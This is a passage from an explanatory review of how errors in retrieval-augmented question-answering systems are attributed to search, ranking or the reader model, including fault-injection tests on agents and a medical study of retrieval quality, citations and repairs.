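Tian and colleagues chose 70% because systems often answered correctly with partial evidence. But if every gold item is necessary, both thresholds can attribute an error to the reader when retrieval missed a fact it needed. If gold items are redundant, requiring full coverage can attribute an error to retrieval when the reader had enough evidence to answer correctly.

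Leung and colleagues compared their rule with their own manual labels for 377 errors, and the two agreed on the stage in 57.8% of cases (kappa of about 0.41). The rule assigned 122 errors to the reader, but the annotators agreed on only 62 of these and assigned 40 to the search. This may be partly because the rule's threshold is lenient, and partly because the annotators looked for the earliest faulty stage while the rule checks the reader first.

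The diagnosis still helped the researchers improve their system, which had made 832 errors on 3,108 English questions. They changed how the software split documents and increased the number of passages retrieved and passed to the reader, which reduced the errors to 534. Errors assigned to the earlier stages fell from 560 to 246, while those assigned to the reader rose from 272 to 288. The reader did not necessarily get worse, since the changes may have supplied missing evidence for some questions that it then answered incorrectly. Because the researchers made the changes together, the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

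Two systems with the same accuracy can also need different repairs. In a case study by Tian and colleagues, letting neighbouring passages overlap barely changed accuracy, but the system without overlap had fewer search failures and more ranking failures. It found more evidence but ranked it too low, so adding a reranker was the sensible next step. In another case, a system with larger embedding and reranking models scored 55%, while one with smaller versions of both scored 59%. More of the larger system's errors came from evidence that it had found but ranked too low.

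The share of errors from each stage also varies with the questions. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% of its system's errors overall to retrieval and 31.0% to generation, but on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, retrieval accounts for 47%. Published shares therefore don't reliably predict where another system will fail.

### Faults that spread through several searches

Assigning an error is harder when a model runs its own searches. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested diagnostic methods by introducing faults at a known step. They took three-step MuSiQue questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly and, at one step, emptied the search results, replaced them with irrelevant text, or added a false or outdated claim. The agent then carried on from there. It still answered correctly in more than 80% of cases, so the researchers scored the methods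 only on the remaining failures:

| Method | Fault at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest step with low coverage | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge model reads the whole run | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair one step and keep the others | 51% | 25% | 48% |
| Always choose step 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The coverage rule chose step 1 in 96 of 100 failures, so its 91% shows almost no ability to diagnose faults. It chose step 1 so often because it checked every step for words from the final answer, which early steps usually don't contain. In the Orla example, the search for the pump's maker would look like a failure because the product sheet has no date. Comparing each step with the evidence needed at that step might work better, but Pothuru and colleagues did not test this.

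Another experiment changed a single fact in otherwise relevant passages. When the fault was at step 2, repairing one step and keeping the rest of the run unchanged identified the right step in 59% of 51 failures. Repairing a step and letting the agent redo everything after it did so in only 14%. Both methods tried step 1 first and stopped as soon as the answer became correct. Redoing the run from step 1 also replaces the faulty result at step 2, so the second method probably scored poorly because it often stopped at step 1. A developer who tests by rerunning an agent should therefore try every step before deciding which one failed.

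All these methods except the one in the last row of the table had access to the reference answer, so they suit test sets better than live systems.

### The medical study

The medical study by Kim and colleagues found weak stages, repaired them and tested the result on new questions. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 annotations for 200 queries, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each query with and without retrieval. With retrieval, they received the top 16 passages from a collection that included research articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia.

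The annotators compared the passages with the must-have statements for each query. These were the results for retrieval:

| | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 (precision) | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Queries with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements covered | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one must-have statement, so even the low coverage figures include partial support. In one case, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy for a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, and Llama used them in its answer.

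The researchers then checked which retrieved passages the models cited:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant (precision) | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that were cited (recall) | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Must-have statements covered by cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |

Both models chose passages better than chance, since only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, but they left more than half of the relevant ones uncited. References from outside the retrieved passages made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. In a manually checked sample of these outside references, annotators could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

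Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's responses with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of complete responses also fell, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama.

In the annotations, 94.0% of the Llama statements that cited a relevant passage were factual, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Irrelevant passages may have caused some of the errors, but these figures don't prove it, because a model may also cite irrelevant passages on difficult points that it would have got wrong anyway.

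For omissions, Kim and colleagues had a better comparison, because they could check whether the same model had covered the same must-have statement without retrieval. These are the average completeness scores without and with retrieval:

| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
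| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The statements in the last row were harder for both models even without retrieval, so comparing the rows only after retrieval would exaggerate the effect of missing evidence. Comparing each row with and without retrieval avoids this problem, and suggests that Llama left out facts it would otherwise have included when the passages did not mention them. The difference between cited and uncited evidence is harder to interpret because a model is more likely to cite a source for a fact it includes, so the citation may not be why it included the fact.

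**The repairs.** To test whether fixing these weaknesses would improve answers, the researchers made two changes. For query reformulation, the model first answered without retrieval, and its reasoning and answer became the search query. For evidence filtering, they trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on the annotators' relevance labels to accept or reject passages. It examined the top 256 and passed on as many as 32 of the ones it accepted. On 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks, none of which the researchers had used to design the repairs, average accuracy was:

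| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Conventional retrieval | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Filtering only | 57.8% | 67.0% |
| Reformulation only | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Both | 60.5% | 68.6% |

For the smaller model, filtering added 1.8 points to conventional retrieval, reformulation added 2.7, and both together added 4.5, the sum of the two. For the larger model, filtering added 0.3, reformulation 1.7, and both together 1.9. Measuring these gains from the no-retrieval score would make them falsely appear to overlap, because each would include the benefit of conventional retrieval. The figures are averages over five benchmarks, and they hide some conflicts between the two methods. On MMLU-Pro, the larger model scored 79.7% with reformulation alone and 75.4% with both.

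Each model answered the same questions under every condition, so this experiment, unlike the annotations, supports a causal claim about the repairs. It is less clear how the repairs worked. The filter removed near misses and replaced them with passages from further down the ranking, so it could raise both precision and coverage. Filtering the original 32 passages without replacing the rejected ones would separate the two effects.

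**Which models benefited.** The researchers then tested the combined repairs on nine models:

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
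| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The repairs improved on conventional retrieval for every model, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, still did no better than they did without retrieval. On 1,278 published clinical cases, conventional retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%. The repairs raised it to 84.4%, and the remaining 1.0-point deficit was within the margin of error. A developer who compared only the two retrieval systems would have seen a clear improvement but missed that GPT-5.4 did as well on these cases without retrieval.

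Kim and colleagues suggest that the strongest models' training already covers most of the established medicine in these tests, so retrieved passages add little and can still cause errors. Retrieval may be more useful for new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, which such benchmarks rarely cover.

They also repeated the expert annotation on a small set of the clinical cases, using Llama 3.1 8B. Across 27 cases, the repairs raised precision in the top eight passages from 41.7% to 53.7% and coverage from 33.6% to 41.1%. Across 45 cases, correct answers rose from 29 to 32, which could easily be chance. The evidence was still unreliable, since 36.3% of the cited passages were irrelevant.

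Reformulation can also carry a model's mistake into the search. In one case about a child with ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, the model's initial reasoning favored parvovirus. The search then targeted evidence of parvovirus and retrieved none for ehrlichiosis.
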